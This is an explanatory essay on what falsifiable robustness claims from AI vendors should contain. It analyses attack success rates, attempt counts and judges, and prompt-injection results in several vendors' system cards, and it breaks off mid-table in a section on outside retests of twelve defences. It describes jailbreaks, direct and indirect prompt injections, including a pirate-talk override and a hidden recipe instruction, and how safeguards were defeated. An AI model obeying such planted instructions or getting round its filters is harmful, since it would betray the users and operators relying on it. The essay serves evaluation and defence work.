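# What a falsifiable robustness claim from an AI model vendor should contain

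## What a robustness claim says and when it can be checked

Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps to its intended behaviour when someone is trying to make it misbehave. AI model vendors regularly claim, for example, that a new model resists manipulation better than the old one, or that a team of testers tried to break it and failed. Buyers usually cannot repeat the tests, so they rely heavily on how the vendor words the claim and what it publishes with it.

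The vendor is the company that builds or sells the model. The buyer uses the model, as when a bank lets an AI agent (a model that can act through tools such as a browser or a mailbox) read customers' email. The attacker wants the system to do something the vendor or buyer has tried to prevent. The attacker could be one of the bank's own customers, or a stranger whose only contact with the bank is an email.

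Vendors make their claims in model cards, system cards, announcements and contracts. A model card describes a single model, its intended use and its test results. A system card also covers the product around the model, including safeguards such as classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. These documents have grown from one page for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to about 60 for GPT-5 in 2025 and more than 200 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026, *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*). Announcements are shorter and promotional. A claim in a contract may become a promise with a remedy attached, though whether a particular statement is a promise or sales talk is a legal question.

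AI model documentation has no common format. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed the documentation of five leading models and 100 model cards and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. Vendors and buyers also want different things from documentation. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied 39 completed copies of a 23-question form that US local governments give to AI vendors, and interviewed 19 people from governments and vendors. The governments wanted material for due diligence, while the vendors often saw the form as marketing or a low-risk chore.

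### Attacks and how testers count them

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to produce output its safeguards are meant to block. For example, a homework helper that refuses to give finished answers might provide them when a pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the answers aloud.

In a direct prompt injection, the user types instructions that override the ones the application's developer gave the model. For example, a customer tells a shop's chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions and talk like a pirate, and the chatbot does. The line between direct prompt injections and jailbreaks is blurry, since one message can defeat both the vendor's safeguards and the developer's instructions.

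An indirect prompt injection is an instruction placed in content that an agent reads. For example, a recipe page might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, telling any AI agent to say that the dish needs bananas. A user who asks for a summary could then get the wrong ingredients without having done anything wrong or seen anything odd. Resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card update, has separate sections for jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks, and prompt injection.

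The usual metric is the attack success rate (ASR): the share of attack attempts, or of attacked scenarios, that meet a stated definition of success. The "or" in that definition matters a great deal. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) divides confirmed jailbreaks by total attempts. More often, according to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, researchers count goals, and a goal can count as met if any one of many attempts gets through. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

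1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% over 90 attempts and 98% over 392. The figure of 392 comes from Huang and colleagues, who gave their own method 392 sampled responses per goal and a rival method one, and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent an open model, Llama 2 7B, 160 supposedly harmful requests with no jailbreak, sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that makes output more random, and got an ASR of 83%. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for single tries at the same requests, with a different judge. An ASR figure should therefore be reported with its *k*, where "ASR at *k*" means the share of scenarios in which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds.

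A person or program also has to decide what counts as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon et al., 2026) used different judges to score the same type of attack, translation into less common languages. The ASR was 96.0% when every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. On one of the three target models, 31 of the 50 answers picked for scoring only translated the request back into English. The gap is usually smaller. In *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, the average ASR was 76.7% when fixed rules did the scoring and 83.3% when a language model did.

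Robustness tests also differ in the kind of attacker they use. A static test set is a fixed list of attacks that does not change in response to the defence. It is easy to run and repeat, but it becomes less useful over time. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI reports that its latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness evaluations, meaning that they score too well for the tests to distinguish between them. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and revises the attack after each failure. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carlini, Athalye and colleagues regard tests without such an attacker as nearly worthless, because existing attacks were tuned against existing defences. They were writing mostly about image classifiers, where other researchers had quickly broken most of the published defences.

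Even an adaptive attacker is limited by the attack budget, which is the attempts, time, money, skill and access that a test allows. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that extra training against attacks seemed to cut the success rate sharply when the attacker ran a small automated search. The improvement looked much smaller with a wider search and up to four times as many steps.

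### What falsifiable means

A claim is falsifiable if someone can describe in advance an observation that would show it to be false. "This lock is strong" is not falsifiable, but "This lock holds for ten minutes against one person with hand tools" is, and anyone with a stopwatch and some tools can check it.

*Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) argues that one successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no period without a successful attack shows it is secure. It mainly criticizes advice of the form "if you don't do X, you are not secure", which no observation can refute. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a large online shop for fifteen years without incident, but this doesn't refute the claim that the password is insecure, because a break-in could still happen. Vague conditions also make claims unfalsifiable. If a claim concerns "a sufficiently motivated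 attacker", nobody can establish that a given attacker was motivated enough. A claim that a protection is sufficient can be falsified, since a single successful attack contradicts it. Most vendor claims about robustness are of this kind, at least by implication.

Carlini and colleagues say a robustness claim should specify a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they write, claims about a defence are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". If a vendor says its chatbot is "robust against misuse", no result can refute the claim, because the vendor can always reply that robust never meant perfect. The claim that a chatbot "cannot be jailbroken" is refuted by the first successful attack, however contrived, and a buyer learns little from that refutation.

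Engineers write assurance cases, which are structured arguments that software is fit for its purpose. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* defines a claim in such a case as a statement that someone can evaluate for truthfulness and that rests on objective evidence.

### Three wordings and what would refute them

"Our most robust model yet" compares a vendor's new model with its older ones. Refuting it means showing that an older model does better on the same test, which no one can do if the vendor doesn't name the test. Anthropic calls Claude Mythos 5.1 its most robust model to date on a particular external benchmark for indirect prompt injection, so anyone with access to the benchmark and the older models could check that claim. But the claim is compatible with almost any level of robustness, since it would be true of a model that fell to 40% of attacks if the best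 older model fell to 41%.

"No successful attack was found" describes the result of a past search. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company reported that outside testers of Claude Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak (a single technique that unblocks a whole class of prohibited behaviours) in over 1,000 hours. Strictly, only proof that somebody had already found such a jailbreak would refute either statement, so one discovered a week later would not. Readers still tend to take these statements as predictions, and how well they support a prediction depends on how hard the testers looked and how well they chose where to look. Carlini and colleagues give an extreme example in which a system fails once in a billion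 random trials, so a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

A sceptic can test the claim "under 1% of scenarios of type X fall to attacker Y within *k* attempts" by drawing 300 fresh scenarios of type X, giving attacker Y *k* attempts at each, and counting how many fall. At a true rate of 1%, about three would fall, and seven or more would fall only about 3% of the time. Vendor and sceptic could therefore agree beforehand that seven refutes the claim. A single successful attack would not refute it, which is fair to the vendor. The claim is also more demanding than it may look, because if *k* is 10 and attempts are independent, each attempt must succeed less than about 0.1% of the time.

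Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack outside the stated threat model is useful research but does not break the defence, because nobody claimed the defence would stop it. A vendor can therefore protect a precise claim from refutation by specifying a weak attacker Y. The claim could be checked, but it would be of little use to a bank that faces stronger attackers.

### Questions to put to every claim

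Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests checking any AI claim by asking what exactly the vendor claims, what it tested, and whether the test supports the claim, but a robustness claim requires more questions than these.

1. Which system and version did the vendor test? For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic ran its tests of agent behaviour without the additional safeguards that it applies in production, so those results describe something other than the product that buyers use. Systems also change after release. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a change log, which at least gives a reader somewhere to look.
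2. Which attacks does the claim cover, and on which surface, meaning the setting (chat, coding, browsing and so on) in which the attacker meets the model?
3. What budget did the attacker have? A buyer needs the number of attempts per scenario above all, and then whether the attacker could adapt.
4. What counts as success, and who or what judges it?
5. How uncertain is the figure? Small samples are one source of error and the judge is another. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected ASR equals the judge's hit rate times the true success rate, plus its false-alarm rate times the remainder. In their example two systems share a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each scores them at 60% and 46%. For very low claimed rates the false alarms can swamp everything: a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will report 1% for a system that nobody can break.
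6. How long does the claim hold? Unless the vendor names a period, nobody can tell whether a success six months after release counts against it.
7. Who can check it? Khuu and colleagues note that much of the sensitive test content behind the GPT-5 card, and the code for running it, is confidential. There is a decent reason for this, since attackers could use the material, but it leaves outsiders to build their own tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces one, which measures whether models' refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Outside testers need to explain themselves too, and *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard form for reporting the context of an audit.
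8. What follows if the claim fails? The vendor might correct the card, fix the system or pay the buyer, and Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026), a law firm's note, warns of legal exposure when a company's AI disclosures and its marketing diverge.

### How published claims measure up

Few published claims come with enough material to answer such questions. *From Claims to Compliance* (Mahule, ICML 2026) graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that evaluates language models. Its three-point scale, aligned with OECD policy principles, runs from well supported to unsubstantiated.

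| Grade | All claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

Resampling the data put the overall well-supported share between 33.5% and 42.8%, so chance in which claims were sampled does not explain the shortfall. Among safety claims, slightly more are unsubstantiated than well supported. A claim with a low grade may still be true, but readers have little evidence for judging it. The sample covers far more than robustness, and cards on Hugging Face come from many kinds of developers, so the percentages may not apply to the largest vendors' system cards.

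In *From Claim to Check*, also at ICML, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers and found that an outsider could directly validate 21% of them from the information released with each claim. The main obstacles included ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to what a checker would need.

Khuu and colleagues examined the wording problem in the GPT-5 system card. Two annotators collected the card's claims, a third expert reviewed them in meetings that took about ten hours, and together they inferred the requirements that the claims seemed to serve. They ended up with 74 claims and 22 requirements. Some were too vague to test. One, that GPT-5 "shall be fair", rested on a single benchmark result and no definition of fairness. Another described an intention to study users' emotional dependency but specified no measurable behaviour.

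The requirements on attacks compare GPT-5 with previous models. It should resist jailbreaks at least as well as they do and perform better than them in prompt-injection evaluations. Nine of the 22 requirements use earlier models as the bar. A GPT-5 as easy to jailbreak as its predecessor would therefore satisfy the jailbreak requirement, however easy that was. The researchers reconstructed the requirements from one card, published in August 2025, and say they would need to interview the people who wrote it to learn whether OpenAI would agree with the list.

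## Prompt-injection figures in system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all test whether their models obey instructions that strangers have planted in web pages, emails and files, but they publish the results in different forms. Anthropic gives attack success rates for several surfaces and numbers of attempts, with and without safeguards. OpenAI has mostly given robustness scores, which count the attacks that failed. Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant but gave no figure.

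Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 still has a section on prompt injection, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card part by part. Two months earlier, in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but added that the new model is in some respect more likely than previous ones to follow malicious instructions. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) omits this exception from its opening summary, which calls the model "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". The headline *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) makes a similar comparison for Claude Haiku 5.5 without giving figures.

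### Claude Opus 5, surface by surface

The July 2026 card for Opus 5 describes three prompt-injection tests that Anthropic ran on different surfaces. In the coding test, Shade, an automated attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan, gets 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. In the computer-use test, where the model operates a graphical interface, Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. The browser test uses attacks by professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), with 10 attempts at each of 129 environments.

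Anthropic ran each test with and without safeguards. In the coding and computer-use tests, the safeguards are probes that inspect tool output before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. The browser test uses "auto mode", which adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions before they are carried out. The figures below are for extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it acts.

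| Surface | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Scenarios broken, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Attacks on coding and computer use succeeded at almost the same rate per attempt, but the roughly 45 successes in coding were spread over 13 scenarios, while the roughly 15 in computer use all came from one. The 0.54% average for computer use therefore greatly understates the risk to a buyer whose work resembles that scenario, while buyers whose work resembles the other 13 computer-use scenarios may face almost none.

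The robustness ranking of Anthropic's models also depends on the surface being attacked. In the browser, without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Claude Sonnet 5. In computer use the order is reversed, with 0.82% for Mythos 5 and 2.25% for Sonnet 5. A vendor's claim that a model is its most robust therefore means little unless it names the surface.

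Some of the differences are probably noise. Probes should not help an attacker, yet attacks succeeded against Mythos 5 in 8 of 40 coding scenarios without probes and 11 with them, and against Opus 4.8 in 7 of 14 computer-use scenarios without probes and 8 with them. Anthropic attributes a smaller increase of the same kind, one extra success in 2,800 attempts, to chance. A gap of two or three scenarios between models is therefore weak evidence that one is more robust.

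The zero in the browser test drew the most attention, and The Decoder pointed out that it holds only with auto mode on. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, which always runs at least the probes, so the 3.70% without safeguards does not apply to any Cowork user. Users who leave auto mode off have the probes but not the classifier, and the card has no browser figure for that setting.

For users with auto mode on, zero broken scenarios out of 129 is a good result, but it doesn't establish a true rate of zero. If 2.3% of comparable scenarios were breakable, a random sample of 129 would still contain no breakable ones about one time in twenty. Even that calculation is generous, because Anthropic curated the environments rather than sampling them at random. Anthropic also argues that an attack must defeat the probes and the classifier independently. Two filters that each miss 5% of attacks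 would together miss 0.25% if their misses were unrelated. But an attack subtle enough to pass one filter may well pass the other, and the browser table gives only the combined result.

### How adaptive the attackers were

In the same card, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", because a model may resist familiar patterns but fail against new ones. Anthropic presents the three surface tests as the remedy, since they test the model against attackers who refine their attacks as they interact with it.

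In the coding test, Shade was trained on the 40 scenarios against "a previous set of models", and Anthropic then used it to attack newer ones. Shade may still have adapted to the newer models during its 200 attempts. Anthropic does not list the earlier models. If they included Opus 4.8, part of the fall in successful attacks from 7.03% of attempts for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5 could be due to Shade's earlier training against Opus 4.8 rather than to greater robustness in Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges this effect elsewhere in the card, where it says that Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on another benchmark are not directly comparable because people had attacked that model while collecting the benchmark's attacks.

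The browser test raises a similar doubt. Anthropic calls it adaptive and says its models never see the 129 environments in training, which is reassuring. But it also says the environments already contain high-quality attacks, so it's hard to tell whether the red-teamers rewrote their attacks after failing against Opus 5, or ever worked against auto mode.

Anthropic argues that the tests, if anything, give the attacker too much advantage, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the deployment they are attacking and repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. The argument about detection seems right for an attacker who keeps sending email to the same bank. The argument about knowledge is weaker for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise in private before planting an injection.

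Earlier cards also included a plainly adaptive test. For Opus 4.8, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic ran a one-week bug bounty in which red-teamers attacked the live model. The bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when the card came out, and Anthropic promised to add the results later. The launch version therefore lacked the only test certain to involve people attacking Opus 5 itself.

Changes in the attacker also make it difficult to compare Anthropic's models across system cards. VentureBeat reported that in the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, no attack succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even with 200 attempts. In the Opus 5 card, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios with extended thinking and 38 of 40 without it. Some of that may be a real decline, since Anthropic acknowledged in the Opus 4.8 card that coding results were worse than for Opus 4.7. But Gray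 Swan designed its Shade attacker to keep improving, so the later model may have faced stronger attacks. Separating the two explanations would require testing Opus 4.6 against the later version of Shade.

In its system card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic also replaced Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark with a new test of indirect injection. Claude models had scored at or near the maximum on the old benchmark for several releases, so the change was reasonable, but it leaves no continuous series of scores from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.

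### From one attempt to many

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from an older Gray Swan benchmark. Very strong attacks got through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If attempts were independent and every scenario equally hard, the rate for *k* attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^*k*, which is 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

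The formula overshoots for other models too. In the last two rows of the table, the one-attempt rate is the average over all 200 attempts.

| Model and test | Rate at one attempt | *k* | Formula | Reported ASR at *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
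| Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

The main reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the scenarios in the Opus 4.5 test, and no chance in the other 37%. The average success rate would be 4.7% (0.63 × 7.5%) at one attempt, 34% within ten and 63% within a hundred. These figures almost exactly match what Gray Swan found. The weak scenarios fall early, and later attempts are wasted on scenarios that will never fall. The real spread of difficulty is surely more complicated than these two groups.

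More generally, let *p*ᵢ be the chance that one attempt succeeds in scenario *i*. The ASR at *k* is then the average of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k* over the scenarios. This curve flattens as *p*ᵢ rises, so any spread in difficulty pulls the average below the value the formula gives for the average *p*. Attackers who learn from their failures raise the ASR, because their later attempts are better than their first. The ASR can therefore exceed the formula's value, though the reported figures in the table all fall below it.

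So nobody can convert a rate at one *k* into a rate at another without knowing how difficulty is spread. Someone who knew only GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1% would have predicted nearly double the reported 20.0% at fifteen attempts. Working backwards from 20.0% gives about 1.5% per attempt, about half the reported 3.1%. The last two rows of the table start at almost the same rate but end at 32.5% and 7.1%. The vendor therefore has to measure the rate at ten attempts if buyers need that figure.

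The Opus 4.6 row also shows that a precise-looking percentage can be based on very few scenarios. Safeguards reduced its figure from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages match 11 and 8 broken scenarios out of 14, the number of computer-use scenarios in the Opus 5 card. If the tests were the same size, the whole improvement comes from three scenarios.

Outside the laboratory, an attacker may also spread attempts over many victims. Anthropic notes that a single instruction planted on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it. At a success rate of 0.2%, a page read by 10,000 agents would compromise about 20 of them, each after a single attempt. The real number could be far from 20, because it depends on whether that particular page exploits a weakness in the model. Still, a rate that sounds negligible to one user may be attractive to an attacker who doesn't care which users are compromised.

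### OpenAI's robustness scores and GPT-Red

In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 on known attacks against connectors, the links that let a model use outside services such as a mailbox. The preceding model had scored 0.998. A robustness score is the share of attacks that fail, so higher is better, the opposite of an ASR. When both count the same attempts,

ASR = 1 − robustness score

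The score of 0.963 therefore corresponds to an ASR of 3.7%, and 0.998 to 0.2%. The scores look close, but attacks succeeded roughly 18 times as often against GPT-5.5 as against its predecessor. A regression of that size is easy to miss when the vendor reports only the share of attacks that failed. OpenAI did, however, publish a figure that made its new model look worse than the old one.

VentureBeat warned readers against comparing OpenAI's 0.963 with the 31.5% that Anthropic reported for Opus 4.8 in the browser. The first figure is the share of attacks resisted and the second is the share that succeeded, but subtracting 0.963 from 1 gives a comparable attack success rate of 3.7%. The larger problem is that OpenAI used known attacks on one surface, while Anthropic's figure comes from 129 browser environments and attackers who, according to VentureBeat, adapted in real time. A model with a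 3.7% attack success rate against known attacks could easily have a much higher rate against new ones. VentureBeat also reported that the 0.963 was all OpenAI disclosed about prompt injection, so buyers have no attempt count, no results for a second surface and no comparison of results with safeguards on and off.

OpenAI has since separated direct from indirect attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covered injection results that OpenAI added to the GPT-5.6 card, in which attacks typed into the chat rarely succeeded and attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. For GPT-6 Sol, the reported scores are 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. Attacks therefore succeeded 0.01% and 2.87% of the time, which makes the indirect rate 287 times as high. A bank whose agent reads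 email from strangers needs the indirect figure, and an average of the two would be of little use to it.

OpenAI's 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol can't be compared directly with the 2.0% that Anthropic reports for Opus 5 on Gray Swan's newer benchmark. Anthropic's figure comes from a different set of attacks and allows fifteen attempts. With a single attempt, the success rate against Opus 5 was 0.2%. Whether GPT-6 Sol is nearly as robust as Opus 5 or far less so depends on the attacks and the attempt count behind OpenAI's number.

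OpenAI changed its methods as well as its categories. In July 2026, it introduced GPT-Red, an automated red-teamer trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with one another. OpenAI's reasons were that the usual tests had become saturated and that existing red-teaming methods did not scale. A trained attacker can generate new attacks for each new model without a new team of people.

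OpenAI uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses and fix them before wider release. This is good for users, but it makes any score against GPT-Red harder to interpret, because a model trained against one attacker will probably resist that attacker and may still be vulnerable to one that uses different methods. A score against an attacker that had no part in the training would be more informative. Anthropic gives a similar assurance when it states that its models never saw the 129 browser environments in training, although this covers the test environments rather than the attackers.

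Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI amended the card's alignment section to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The same caution applies to a near-perfect prompt-injection score.

### Google and Meta

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes how the company measures attack success internally. In its Actor Critic method, an attacking model proposes an injection, the system under attack returns a probability score, and the attacking model uses the score to improve its next proposal. Google then tests the injections on varied conversation histories that the attacking model has not seen. To succeed, an injection must extract sensitive user information from whichever conversation it is placed in.

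This definition of success is clear and demanding. Google points out that it is harder to meet than getting the model to misbehave in some generic way, so a low rate on this test would not mean a low rate on one with a looser definition. Google also argues that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is. Anthropic makes much the same point in its warning about fixed sets.

Google's public claims about its models have been less exact. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had trained Gemini on scenarios with automatically generated injections, and that this "significantly" improved the model's ability to ignore them and lowered the attack success rate. Only evidence that the rate had stayed level or risen on Google's own test could refute this claim. For Gemini 3, VentureBeat found that Google listed prompt injection under mitigations and gave no figure. Google's *Gemini 3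 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers four risk domains, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information; cybersecurity; machine-learning research; and harmful manipulation. It also takes an exploratory approach to misalignment. The report's red-teaming results cover what the model could help someone do, rather than whether a third party's web page can take control of it.

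The security company PromptArmor says that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of attacks on agents doing office work, is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has an interest in making its attacks look strong. But the claim also implies that Gemini 4 Carbon withstood the attacks in every other benchmark PromptArmor knew of, and PromptArmor has no obvious reason to flatter Google. The claim is at least falsifiable, because one earlier successful attack in another benchmark would refute it.

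VentureBeat found no injection figure in Meta's card either. Meta's model Muse Spark does have a published figure, but Anthropic published it.

### Anthropic's comparison with its rivals

The Opus 5 card compares Claude models with other vendors' models on Gray Swan's newer benchmark, which grew out of a public competition to find indirect injections that worked against AI agents (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). For the benchmark, participants attacked frontier models in 28 new scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. An attack succeeded if it got the agent to do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or making an unwanted payment. After removing duplicates, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models.

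| Model | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

It's natural to be suspicious of a table in which the vendor's own models take the first five places. Anthropic decided which benchmark to report and when to replace the old one. It doesn't say whether Claude's training included attacks similar to those in this benchmark, although it does give an assurance on this point for its browser environments. Vendors also tend to publish the comparisons they win. A buyer would learn more from a table that Anthropic had promised, before it knew the scores, to publish.

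Several facts support the table's ranking. Anthropic built the benchmark with Gray Swan, other AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. Staff of OpenAI and Meta, whose models score badly, co-wrote the competition paper. The test conditions may also have favoured the rivals in one respect, because Anthropic tested Claude without additional safeguards, while the other models ran on public endpoints that may have had some. The gap is also large, with Muse Spark's rate more than eight times that of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol's ten times. A modest bias in Anthropic's favour could change those ratios without changing which model ranks first.

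The order within the Claude family is much less certain. If each of the 1,130 attacks ran once, Opus 5's one-attempt rate of 0.2% is about two successes, and Opus 4.8's 0.5% is about six. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model with different safeguards, yet Fable 5 scored 2.8% and Mythos 5 2.6%. The gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 is only three times as large. When Mythos 5 came out, Anthropic reported that it had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Opus 5 took first place in July, but the evidence for that ranking may be only a few attacks.

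The comparison also uses a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, a weakness that Anthropic describes on the next page of the card. It can show that Opus 5 is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at resisting attacks that worked on other models, but not how well either would resist skilled people who spent a week attacking it specifically. The competition's participants found these attacks, and participants in a new competition against Opus 5 would presumably find others.

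### Which figures an outsider could reproduce

The Gray Swan comparison is the easiest of these results for others to repeat, because the rivals' endpoints are public and organisations other than Anthropic helped build the benchmark. OpenAI is well placed to dispute the 20.0% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol if it thinks the figure is unfair. A tester without the 1,130 attacks could collect new ones using the competition's general method, but that would be a new measurement, not a check on Anthropic's.

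To repeat the coding and computer-use results, a tester would need the same scenarios and the same version of Shade. The card gives the scenario counts and attempt limits, but its description of these two tests does not define what counted as a success. The browser test is harder to repeat because Anthropic developed it internally and selected the 129 environments itself. However, a program inside each environment checks whether an attack worked, so the result does not depend on a judge's opinion.

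OpenAI's 0.963 is a score on a set of known connector attacks, and only someone with that set could recompute it. Repeating a score against GPT-Red would require access to GPT-Red. Google describes its method in enough detail for a well-funded laboratory to build something similar, but the laboratory would have no published rate for Gemini 3 to compare its result with.

Claims about hosted models are also harder to check because the vendor can change or withdraw the version it tested. Anyone can download an open-weight model, keep that exact version, and run the same attacks on it years later. If an open-weight vendor published its attacks and their success rate, outsiders could keep checking the claim indefinitely. But publishing the attacks would also make them available to anyone who wanted to use them, and the vendor could not update copies that people had already downloaded, as it could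 a hosted model.

An outsider can sometimes test a product without being able to reproduce the vendor's figure. Anyone with access to Claude Cowork could turn on auto mode and attack their own account. A successful attack would matter to other users, but it would not contradict Anthropic's result, which covers only 129 particular environments. It could count as a refutation only if Anthropic had said in advance what rate it expects in environments it did not choose.

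## What happened when outsiders retested published claims

Outsiders who cannot reproduce a vendor's figure can still test the same kind of system with new attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections this way. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

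The fourteen authors come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and elsewhere, so they are outsiders to most of the defences they tested but not really to the industry. They mostly tested defences from research papers rather than the models that system cards describe. One target, Model Armor, is a commercial Google product that Google's own researchers helped to break.

### Twelve defences under stronger attack

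Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording that an algorithm has tuned to block known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that flag suspicious text.

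Data Sentinel and MELON depend on information the attacker isn't supposed to have. Data Sentinel prompts a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the key is missing from the output. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with a harmless dummy request in place of the user's. If the same tool calls appear in both runs, they probably came from an injection.

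Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attack. Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to find changes to a text that would help the attacker. Reinforcement-learning attacks train an attacking model by rewarding it for success. In search attacks, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most promising attempts so far. The fourth kind is human red-teaming.

The attack budgets were large by the standards of the original papers but small for a determined attacker. The reinforcement-learning attacker had 32 sessions of five rounds on each sample, or 160 tries. The search attack could make up to 800 queries per scenario. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. Gradient attacks need far more queries. The standard method makes 256,000 (500 steps of 512) to produce one short string, and the researchers used it only on RPO.

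The gradient attack succeeded against RPO 96% of the time, and reinforcement learning 98%. Reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, although Data Sentinel's developers had reported that their defence missed almost no attacks. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and injections, but the search attack raised it to 96%. The table gives AgentDojo results for the other seven defences, on two underlying models.

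| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
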